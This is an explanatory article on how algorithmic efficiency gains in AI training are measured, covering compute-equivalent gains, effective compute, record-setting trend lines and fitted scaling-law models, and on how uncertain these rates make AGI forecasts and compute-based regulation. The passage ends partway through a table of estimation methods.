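# How stable measured algorithmic efficiency gains in AI are, and what forecasts built on them can support

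## What algorithmic efficiency is and how forecasts use it

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation developers need to train a model to a given level of capability. During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters, often billions of them) until the model does well on example data. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and over the years researchers find ways to get the same result with less of it. In an early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how much computation later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the present wave of interest in neural networks. By 2019, it was one forty-fourth of the original amount.

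An efficiency gain has much the same effect as a larger computing budget, because a developer who needs less computation for an old result can use the rest for a new one. Forecasters therefore use the yearly gain, called the efficiency rate, to estimate how soon AI systems will reach a given level of ability. Economists use it to judge whether AI systems that do AI research would speed up their own development. Some authors call it "software progress".

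### The scaling curve

Researchers count training computation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule in its estimates. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a six followed by 22 zeros. Compute varies too widely between models to show clearly on an ordinary axis, so charts use a logarithmic scale, where each step of equal length multiplies the quantity by the same factor. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, so 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP are three orders of magnitude apart.

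Suppose a developer trains the same kind of model several times, each time with more compute, and plots capability against compute on such a scale. The points form a rising line called the scaling curve. The developer then changes something, such as filtering the training text, and trains the series again. If the change helps, the model reaches every level of capability with less compute, so the curve moves to the left. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses this picture to introduce algorithmic efficiency.

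The size of the shift is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model with the old method on an amount of compute C, using that compute as well as the method allows, and record its performance.
2. Apply the new method with the same C and record the better performance.
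3. Estimate the compute C′ with which the old method would have reached that better performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In their toy example, the old method would have needed five times the compute, so the gain is 5. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the comparison at a fixed level of performance instead. If a language model needs three times as much compute under the old method as under the new one to reach the same result, the gain is 3. The two procedures give the same gain when the old and new curves are parallel. Otherwise, the gain depends on the size of the training run, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write it as a function of compute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Calculating any compute-equivalent gain also requires a reference algorithm, the older method used for the first curve.

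Compute gives a common unit for measuring progress on different tasks, while test scores are hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, although each is a step of about five points, and there is no obvious way to convert accuracy on photographs into a Go rating. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a technique can raise the score on one test as much as five times the training compute would without being as useful overall. Learning to use a calculator makes a model better at arithmetic, whereas a larger training run tends to improve it at most things.

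Dollars would be a worse unit than FLOP for measuring algorithmic efficiency. Hernandez and Brown compare the two for training an image classifier to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a later and stronger design than AlexNet. The number of FLOP fell by a factor of 10, while the dollar cost in a public competition fell by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60. Besides better algorithms, the dollar figure reflects better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware, most of which a FLOP count leaves out.

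### Effective compute

Physical compute is the number of operations a training run performs. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the run's methods relative to a base year. It represents the physical compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with base-year methods. For example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with methods 100 times as efficient as those of the base year has an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP. The same run has a different effective compute if the base year changes, so figures for effective compute mean little without the base year.

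Hernandez and Brown offered one of the first such figures for AI. The largest training runs of 2018 used about 300,000 times the compute of those of 2012, and over the same years efficiency at the AlexNet task rose 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They call this the more speculative part of their work. One reason for caution is that the 25-fold gain comes from a single image task, while the largest runs of 2018 trained systems to play games and process language. Another is that nobody has ever trained a 2012 design with 7.5 million times the compute of 2012, so any effective compute figure of this kind rests on a guess about how an old method would have performed at a scale where no one tried it.

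This is still the standard calculation. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for growing investment in it, and 3 for algorithms. They round the result, 11.25, down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year. The first two factors together make physical compute grow by a little under 4 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts that growth at about 5 times for the most compute-intensive models. On a logarithmic scale the three factors add, contributing roughly 0.18, 0.40 and 0.48 orders of magnitude. Algorithms thus supply nearly half of the yearly growth in this estimate, but their factor is much less certain than the one for hardware.

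### Yearly factors and doubling times

Some sources give the efficiency rate as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, then after m months it has grown by g raised to the power m/12. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for m gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The same number of months is the time in which the compute needed for a fixed capability halves. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and some published figures lie below 2.

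| Efficiency rate (times a year) | Doubling time (months) | Orders of magnitude a year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 18 | 0.20 | about 10 times |
| 3 | 7.6 | 0.48 | 243 times |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.00 | 100,000 times |
| 60 | 2 | 1.78 | about 780 million times |

The last column shows why extrapolations are so sensitive to the rate. Rates of 3 and 10 times a year differ by a factor of only about 3.3, but after five years the cumulative gains differ by a factor of about 400.

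The conversion also makes results comparable. Hernandez and Brown report a 16-month doubling time for image classification, or about 1.7 times a year. Ho and colleagues find a doubling time of 8.4 months for language models, or 2.7 times a year, which later authors usually round to 3. Moore's law, the observation that computer hardware doubles in performance about every two years, works out at 1.4 times a year. More recently, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Spread evenly over seven years, that is about 2.5 times a year, or a doubling every nine months.

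Economists often prefer log points, the natural log of the yearly factor g. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes 0.92 log points a year as a central value, which is a yearly factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5.

### What the gains include

"Algorithmic" is a slightly misleading word for these gains, because most estimates compare finished models, which differ in their training data as well as their design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, algorithms and data as three separate drivers of progress, but estimates of the efficiency rate ordinarily combine the last two. Epoch AI suspects that better data may account for most of the measured gain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, and often to text that other models write for training.

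Distillation, one technique of this sort, is a problem for the whole framework. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That looks like a more than 30-fold gain, but the usual accounting ignores the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI notes that such a gain also doesn't help a developer who wants to surpass the best existing model. If the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets developers reproduce its results with less compute, but it doesn't let another run of 10²⁵ FLOP achieve better results. Effective compute treats every saving as extra compute, so it overstates the gain from distillation.

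Estimates also differ in how much of training they cover. Ho and colleagues cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of general text. They leave out later improvements, such as further training on selected examples or prompting the model to reason in steps. Most of the later improvements surveyed by Davidson and colleagues helped more on the tests used than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and they typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. According to Epoch AI, no existing estimate fully captures the contribution of this later stage, because public data on the compute it uses are scarce.

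Training efficiency is also separate from inference efficiency, the amount of useful work that a finished model does per unit of compute when it runs. Hernandez and Brown chose to measure training because they cared more about which systems people could build than about the cost of running them. For a forecast of when someone will first train a system of a given ability, that is the right choice. Tadepalli asks whether AI systems could take over AI research and accelerate it, and there inference efficiency matters more, since it determines how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. (His "effective compute" is accordingly inference compute multiplied by inference efficiency, a different quantity from the one defined above.)

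Training and inference efficiency may improve at similar rates. In image classification, Hernandez and Brown found that inference efficiency rose 18-fold over five years, doubling every 15 months, compared with every 16 months for training, though from very few data points. For recent language models, Genewein and colleagues give an inference efficiency gain of about 3 times a year, close to common estimates for training. They also report that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen faster, by 5 to 10 times a year in one study and 13 times in another. But prices also reflect competition and cheaper hardware, so the fall in price is a poor guide to efficiency unless a study removes those effects.

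### From research to a date

A forecast that uses the efficiency rate starts with research input, mainly researchers' work and the compute they use for experiments. This input improves algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying efficiency by physical compute gives effective compute. The forecaster then finds the year in which effective compute is projected to reach a threshold thought sufficient for some capability.

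If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the rounded rate from Genewein and colleagues, developers will reach a threshold 1,000 times above the effective compute of today's largest runs in three years. If algorithms stopped improving tomorrow but physical compute kept growing 3.75 times a year, reaching that threshold would take a little over five years.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that compute-based models of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) typically base their threshold on an estimate of the human brain's computing capacity. It criticizes these models for assuming, without demonstrating, that brain-equivalent compute leads to AGI. If that assumption is wrong, the forecast date will be wrong even if efficiency is measured accurately.

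Laws and treaties can also set thresholds, usually in physical compute because inspectors can count it, but rising efficiency weakens these limits. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and whose text assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a permitted run two years after the cap takes effect could match one that needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to lower the cap each year as fast as efficiency rises. *The Closing Window* adds that as the compute requirement falls, developers can more easily meet it with small, unmonitored clusters of chips. If one consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model, control through compute would probably fail altogether.

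The last step of the chain can also feed back into the first. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, human labour and AI capabilities together produce efficiency gains. Efficiency and training compute together raise AI capabilities, which then contribute to the next round of research. Whether that loop speeds up or peters out depends heavily on how much efficiency a given amount of research yields. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with six uncertain inputs and found that knowing the efficiency rate alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing the other five together.

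These forecasts therefore depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic efficiency gains. Researchers disagree about what the published rates measure, since the figures combine new algorithms with better data and the effects of larger training runs. It is also unclear whether the rate is stable enough across periods and scales to extrapolate. A forecaster who accepts some version of the rate still has to work out how far the forecast date moves if the rate is 2 or 10 instead of 3.

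## Tracking the least compute needed for a fixed capability

The simplest way to measure the efficiency rate is to choose one level of capability and follow how much training compute developers need to reach it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the capability, usually as a score on a test.
2. List the models that reach that score, with their release dates and training compute.
3. Go through the list in order of release. Keep the first model, and after it only those that used less compute than every model before them.
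4. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date for the remaining models, and fit a straight line.
5. Read off the slope. If the line falls by s orders of magnitude a year, the efficiency rate is 10 to the power s, so a fall of 0.48 means 3 times a year.

Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It needs little theory of how capability grows with compute, because the models on a line all meet the same standard. But step 3 discards most of the data, and a line often has only a handful of points.

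### Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown applied this idea to neural networks. They fixed the capability at AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. They retrained most of the later designs from public code and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet. AlexNet took 90 passes through the photographs. EfficientNet, the record holder in 2019, took 4 passes and used about half as many operations per photograph, which together account for the 44-fold reduction in operations.

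Four other designs held the record in between, with savings of 4.3, 11, 21 and 25 times. Most of the networks in the study never held it. VGG-11, for instance, used 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, although its final accuracy was higher.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* criticizes this approach because its results are sensitive to the exact benchmark and threshold. A footnote in Hernandez and Brown's paper supports the criticism. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured saving would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Over seven years, that only lowers the rate from 1.7 to 1.6 times a year. The choice of task mattered much more. In machine translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, a doubling of efficiency every six months. For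 the video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its system with a fifth of the compute only two months later, a doubling every 25 days. Hernandez and Brown warned against comparing the Dota 2 figure with the others, since it came from one team over a very short time.

These numbers are out of date because they describe systems from before the era of large language models. Researchers still use the method, and the problem with the Dota figure has recurred in newer work.

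### Language models, 2023 to 2025

Aaron Scher applied the method to recent language models in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Scher couldn't retrain the models, as Hernandez and Brown had done, so he used public data. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database, keeping only the estimates that Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely", and measured capability with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

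He set thresholds every five points on the index, from 5 to 65, and counted a model towards every threshold it reached. Only one model set a record at 65, which wasn't enough to draw a line, so twelve lines remained.

| Index score | Record-setting models | First and last record | Efficiency rate (times a year) | Scher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 15.7 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70 | 5 |
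| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 10.9 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8.6 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210 | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 16.6 | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 25.9 | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 16.5 | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000 | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11.3 | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 5.7 | 0 |

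Scher averaged the slopes of the lines, using weights he chose by judgement, and got 1.76 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed score falls about 60-fold a year and halves every 2 months. At the median slope, it falls 16-fold a year and halves every 2.9 months.

The median is a better summary than the weighted figure. The line at 45 points accounts for 30% of the weighted total, and leaving it out lowers the weighted figure from 57 to about 25 times a year. Four of the nine lines with nonzero weight also cover less than nine months, so their yearly rates are extrapolated from part of a year.

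As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher and took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That 11-fold reduction is equivalent to a 47-fold reduction per year, so steep falls in training compute also appear when comparing models from the same company.

Scher's own overall estimate for the coming year was 20 times, and MIRI gives his 80% interval as 2 to 200. That interval includes the 3 times a year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for pre-training in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of approach to check its main method and found a similar spread, from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10.

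### Short gaps and wasteful first models

Ho and colleagues use two models from the summer of 2025 to warn that the method can fail. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through these two points implies that the compute needed for that capability falls fivefold a month, or about 244 million-fold (5¹²) a year.

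The two companies had developed their models side by side, and one used far less compute, so the fivefold improvement was not discovered in those few weeks. The method counts this difference between developers as progress over time, which exaggerates the yearly rate more when the releases are closer together. If one model needs R times less compute than another released t years earlier, the yearly rate is R to the power 1/t. A twofold error in a compute estimate therefore changes the yearly rate by about 10% if the releases are seven years apart, but by a factor of four if they are six months apart.

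Scher's line at 45 points has the same fault. It begins with Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with roughly a tenth of the compute. A commenter on his post argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were driving his results. The commenter thought both developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for poor methods, so any later model of ordinary efficiency would look like a breakthrough.

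Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted rate fell from 57× to 44× per year, and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew the claim that the two models explained the result, but still thought it was a bad sign that one or two models could change the average so much. He proposed measuring separately how fast developers catch up with inefficient leaders and with efficient ones.

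The line at 20 points illustrates the merits of that proposal. On paper it is the best line in the table, with eight record-setting models over 28 months. It starts with OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 21.5 and so only just cleared the threshold, and it gives a rate of 8.6 times a year. When Scher kept only the "confident" compute estimates, GPT-4 dropped out, the line started with Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, and the rate rose to 40 times a year. At the lower thresholds, GPT-4 is a misleading starting point because weaker models trained with less compute had probably passed them earlier. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scores 8.3, but the database has no compute figure for it.

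The critic's other main objection was that the slopes varied so widely. Depending on which compute estimates Scher included, the slopes of individual lines ranged from 1.15 times a year to more than 10¹⁶ times a year. Scher replied that he had little confidence in any particular number, but that most of the lines were still well above the 3 times a year he had previously believed. The critic agreed that 3 times a year was too low for this kind of progress.

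DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. In his post, Scher predicted that a year later, the least training compute needed to reach 65 would be 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 20 times less. In the discussion, the critic predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 13 times less, and added that benchmark scores would make progress look faster than it was. The forecast date has passed, but a fair check requires scores on the 2025 version of the index, and Scher expected its mix of tests to change.

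### Gaps and errors in the data

Leading developers often keep their training compute secret, so the database lacks many of the models that may have reached a score first. OpenAI's o1 would have preceded Grok 3 at the same capability level, plausibly with less compute, and including it would have made the trend line for that level less steep. Missing models can also make the measured rate too low, since an efficient secret model might have set a later record. The critic thought this downward bias was the larger of the two.

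The compute errors that affect the result tend to be underestimates, because step 3 keeps only the models that used the least compute. If the database lists too little compute for a model, that model can set the record and keep it. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200 times a year, largely because of a few entries he later judged to be wrong.

The capability scores are also biased towards later models, because their developers have had more time to tune them to popular tests and the questions are more likely to have leaked into their training text. Scher accepted both points. His index leans towards recent kinds of task, such as using software tools, which few developers trained for in 2023, so an older model can score poorly even if it was good at what people wanted at the time.

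### Comparisons over five and seven years

Estimates of the annual gain are less sensitive to error when the models compared are further apart in time. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Because this comparison holds compute fixed, Epoch AI has to convert the higher score into a compute saving, which it does using how MMLU scores rose with compute among OpenAI's models without step-by-step reasoning. It estimates that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, or very roughly 30 to 3,000 over the whole period. The range is wide partly because the conversion again relies on an assumption about how capability grows with compute.

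In a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 chips for a week at $8 per chip-hour. A model trained with nanochat, his public code for training small language models, passes GPT-2's score on a collection of 22 tests after three hours on eight newer chips, for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold over seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 a year.

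Much of that fall isn't algorithmic. The number of chip-hours dropped about 220-fold, but each of the newer chips does far more work in an hour, and the hourly price also fell from $8 to about $3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay that argues most published rates are too high, suggests how the 600 might break down:

- 6 times from cheaper hardware
- 5 times from better learning algorithms
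- 2.5 times from software that makes fuller use of the chips
- 8 times from better training text

The essay gives these factors as a plausible guess, without detailed checks. If they are about right, everything except hardware contributed a 100-fold gain, or 1.9 times a year. Fuller use of the chips saves money without reducing the number of operations, so it doesn't count as algorithmic efficiency in the sense used here. Excluding fuller chip use, the gain is 40-fold, or 1.7 times a year.

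Both comparisons give rates well below Scher's median of 16 times a year, which is evidence against treating 16 or 60 times a year as a long-run rate. Scher's median could still be correct, because both comparisons reach back before 2023 and progress may have sped up since. Efficiency gains may also be larger for bigger models, and GPT-2 is tiny by present standards.

### Compute outside the final training run

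Distillation distorts the rate even when every compute figure is accurate, because the figure for the small model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. DistilBERT took 3% as much compute as its teacher, BERT, but a developer who had to train both would use 103%. If ten such students shared one teacher, each would account for 13%, or about an eighth of BERT's compute. The correct figure therefore depends on whether someone has already trained the teacher and how many students share it.

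Researchers disagree about whether to count distilled models. Ho and colleagues exclude them from their main estimate because they want to know how capability depends on the compute of the final run. Scher considers the exclusion unprincipled for a study of catching up, since developers will naturally use existing models to train new ones. He is right for that question, as long as the developers catching up have access to the models they would train from. He notes that they sometimes don't, citing a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees from its Claude models. Outsiders also often can't tell which models to exclude. Ho and colleagues think OpenAI may have partly distilled even o3, a leading model when it came out, from GPT-4.5.

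It is also unclear whether distillation can keep lowering the compute requirement year after year. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argued that it gives a large gain once, when developers first adopt it, after which small models improve only as fast as their teachers. The author replied that improving teachers are enough for a steady fall, because a better teacher produces a better student of the same size, so a developer can match last year's student with a smaller model. On this account, distillation would stop lowering the requirement if the largest models stopped improving.

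Higher compute use when running a model also offsets some of the saving in training. In the Qwen comparison, the newer model reasons at length before it answers and generated about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, while the older one generated 8.5 million. Scher gives this little weight because a single task usually costs little to run; in one study, language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. His critic replied that running costs do matter at the edge of what models can usefully do. A forecast of what a group with few chips could do would have to count the compute for both training and running a model.

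### Catch-up and frontier progress

Such a line measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed for something a model can already do. Forecasting when a model will first do something new requires measuring frontier progress, the gain that better methods give to the most advanced developers. Frontier progress is much harder to observe because nobody trains old designs with the compute of much later runs. Scher points out that if anyone did, a later model that matched the result with less compute would give another measurement of catch-up progress.

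Catch-up should be faster because followers know the goal is attainable and often know roughly how the leader reached it. They can also train on the leader's outputs. And the leader may have used much more compute than necessary in order to be first, which followers can avoid.

But catch-up isn't an upper limit on frontier progress. If extra compute brings diminishing improvements at the frontier, a better method there may be worth an enormous amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown suspected that their 44-fold figure left out most of the progress in image recognition, because AlexNet was itself a large advance over earlier systems. They also guessed that simply enlarging DQN, a 2013 game-playing system, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo needed, a gain that a trend starting with AlphaGo leaves out.

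Scher's rates are therefore most useful for judging how soon smaller developers can copy the leaders. If a capability first takes 10²⁶ FLOP and the compute needed falls by a factor of 20 each year, it will take 10²⁴ FLOP after about 18 months. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, the same drop will take a little over four years. Forecasts of the leaders' next models that use these rates would include reductions in compute from imitation and distillation, which the leaders can't get because they have no stronger model to learn from.

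## Fitting a statistical model to many models at once

For their 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues tried fitting trend lines to record-setting models but decided not to rely on the results. In their data, the compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, compared with every 6.9 months for Gopher, a larger DeepMind model, and every 14.9 months for Nvidia's Megatron-LM. The choice of reference model therefore changed the estimated speed of progress by a factor of up to 2.5.

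The language model study instead used a single equation that predicts a model's performance from its size, training data and release date. Fitting the equation to all the models at once gives one rate of efficiency improvement, averaged over many levels of performance. Epoch AI had already used this approach on image classifiers, where it gave a halving time of nine months. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, describes the method's drawbacks in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024). It needs a lot of data, which is rarely available, and it assumes a particular scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

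### The 2024 estimate for pre-training

Ho and colleagues collected results, mostly from published papers, for over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, and tested 25 themselves. About 231 had all the information the equation needs. Their training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude. The main analysis uses at most three models from each paper so that a few papers don't dominate the result.

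All the results measure how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia (the WikiText collections) or from Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly news articles. The loss L is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. Papers usually report perplexity, which is e^L. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

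The starting point is a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

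This law describes one fixed method of training. To include progress, Ho and colleagues replace N and D with effective parameters N′ and effective data D′, which grow exponentially with time even if the real quantities stay the same:

N′ = N × e^(pt) and D′ = D × e^(qt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference year, and p and q are the yearly growth rates. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute is about 6N′D′. For a run of fixed size, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(p+q) a year, which is the efficiency rate.

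Ho and colleagues compared around 90 versions of the equation by leave-one-out cross-validation. They fit each version to all the language models except one, predicted the loss of the omitted model, and repeated this for every model. The version they chose lets A and B differ between the test texts but uses the same exponents and growth rates for all of them. It leaves out E, which they could not estimate well. A version with two more parameters had a prediction error of 0.0485, compared with 0.0486 for the one they chose.

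The chosen version explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Versions in which the exponents change over time explained 88 to 91%, so the data provide little evidence about whether new algorithms help equally at every scale or more in larger runs.

The resulting doubling time of 8.4 months has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to growth of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. The fitted coefficients give a similar doubling time. For data, the exponent β is 0.040 and progress shrinks the data term by 0.036 log points a year, so q = 0.036/0.040 = 0.90. For parameters, the exponent is 0.068 and the annual reduction is 0.004 log points, so p = 0.004/0.068 = 0.06. The sum of p and q is 0.96, which gives growth of e^0.96, or 2.6 times a year, and a doubling time of 8.7 months. The published 8.4 months differs slightly because it is a median over repeated fits.

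On these figures, nearly all of the gain comes from needing less data. That agrees with the suspicion that better data explains most of the progress, but the evidence is weak because neither yearly coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero. In repeated fits to resampled data, a higher coefficient for parameters went with a lower one for data, and only their combined effect was fairly stable. Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes made most of the gain appear to come from parameters instead.

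Dividing by a small exponent also magnifies errors. One year of progress lowers perplexity by only about 10%, but dividing by the exponent turns that into a large saving in compute. The 95% interval for β runs from 0.023 to 0.062. If the yearly coefficient stays at 0.036, the data saving alone is a factor of 4.8 a year at the bottom of that range and 1.8 at the top.

Newer models can use more of the preceding text to predict a token, which lowers the loss and may also account for some of the fall in perplexity. Ho and colleagues estimate that this effect could be 10 to 60% as large as the yearly improvement from algorithms. They regard longer contexts as partly an algorithmic achievement, so it is debatable how much of this effect to subtract.

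The equation also gives an estimate of how much the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, helped. Switching to it improved performance about as much as using 7.2 times the compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The central estimate equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, the measured rates imply that better algorithms improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues warn that they did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Few early researchers could have trained an old design with enough compute to reveal one. Ho and colleagues also caution that some recent methods might give little or no benefit in small models, so the 22,000-fold figure doesn't mean that someone could now train a tiny model to match a large one.

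### How wide the interval should be

The published interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months assumes the chosen equation is correct. When Ho and colleagues combined the ten versions of the equation that predicted best, the median doubling time was 7.8 months, close to the main result, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. Those limits correspond to efficiency gains of 256 times and 1.6 times a year. The fast end looks implausible, but the versions that produced it predicted the held-out results about as well as the chosen one.

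Ho reports in Epoch AI's newsletter that a later reanalysis with updated data also produced a wider 95% interval, from 1.5 to 64 times a year, while the central estimate stayed at about 3. Ho also reports that the study's code had a bug, which made little difference to the numbers.

Recent publications still use the narrower interval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a 2024 study's range of about 2 to 6 times a year, and Tadepalli lists 4.5 to 14.3 months among the estimates behind his baseline rate. A reader who takes those ranges at face value will think the rate is known much more precisely than it is.

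### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Perplexity on Wikipedia text is a poor guide to whether a model can write software or solve mathematical problems. Benchmarks for these skills exist, but most become too easy within a few years, so no single one covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It uses 1,324 scores and excludes models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

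Their equation gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. As capability rises, the score climbs towards 100% along an S-shaped curve, which is steeper when s is larger. Two models can be compared even if they were run on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks. If model X was run on benchmarks 1 and 2 and model Y on benchmarks 2 and 3, benchmark 2 helps place both models and all three benchmarks on the same scale.

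The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues fix them by giving WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues don't use release dates or training compute to calculate the capability scores, so what the next step is meant to measure isn't already built into them.

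A single number can't capture all the differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, do better on a software benchmark than their overall capability predicts and worse on one that involves images.

To estimate the efficiency rate, Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the capability a developer gains from more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of those methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

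They estimated k from groups of models that one developer had trained with the same recipe on different amounts of compute. Three groups had enough data, each with four models from Meta's LLaMA series. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. They then calculated b for every model with known compute and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones. Algorithmic efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

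The paper also tries several other ways of estimating the rate:

| Method | Slope k | Efficiency rate (times a year) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA family only | 0.18 | 5 | 2–10 |
| LLaMA 2 family only | 0.20 | 4 | 1–10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 family only | 0.12 | 20 | 7–50 |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6 | 1–50 |
| One slope through all models, ignoring dates | 0.22 | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| Ordinary regression on compute and date | about 0.12 | 20 | 7–40 |
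| Direct observation at fixed capability | not needed | about 10 | 2–400 |

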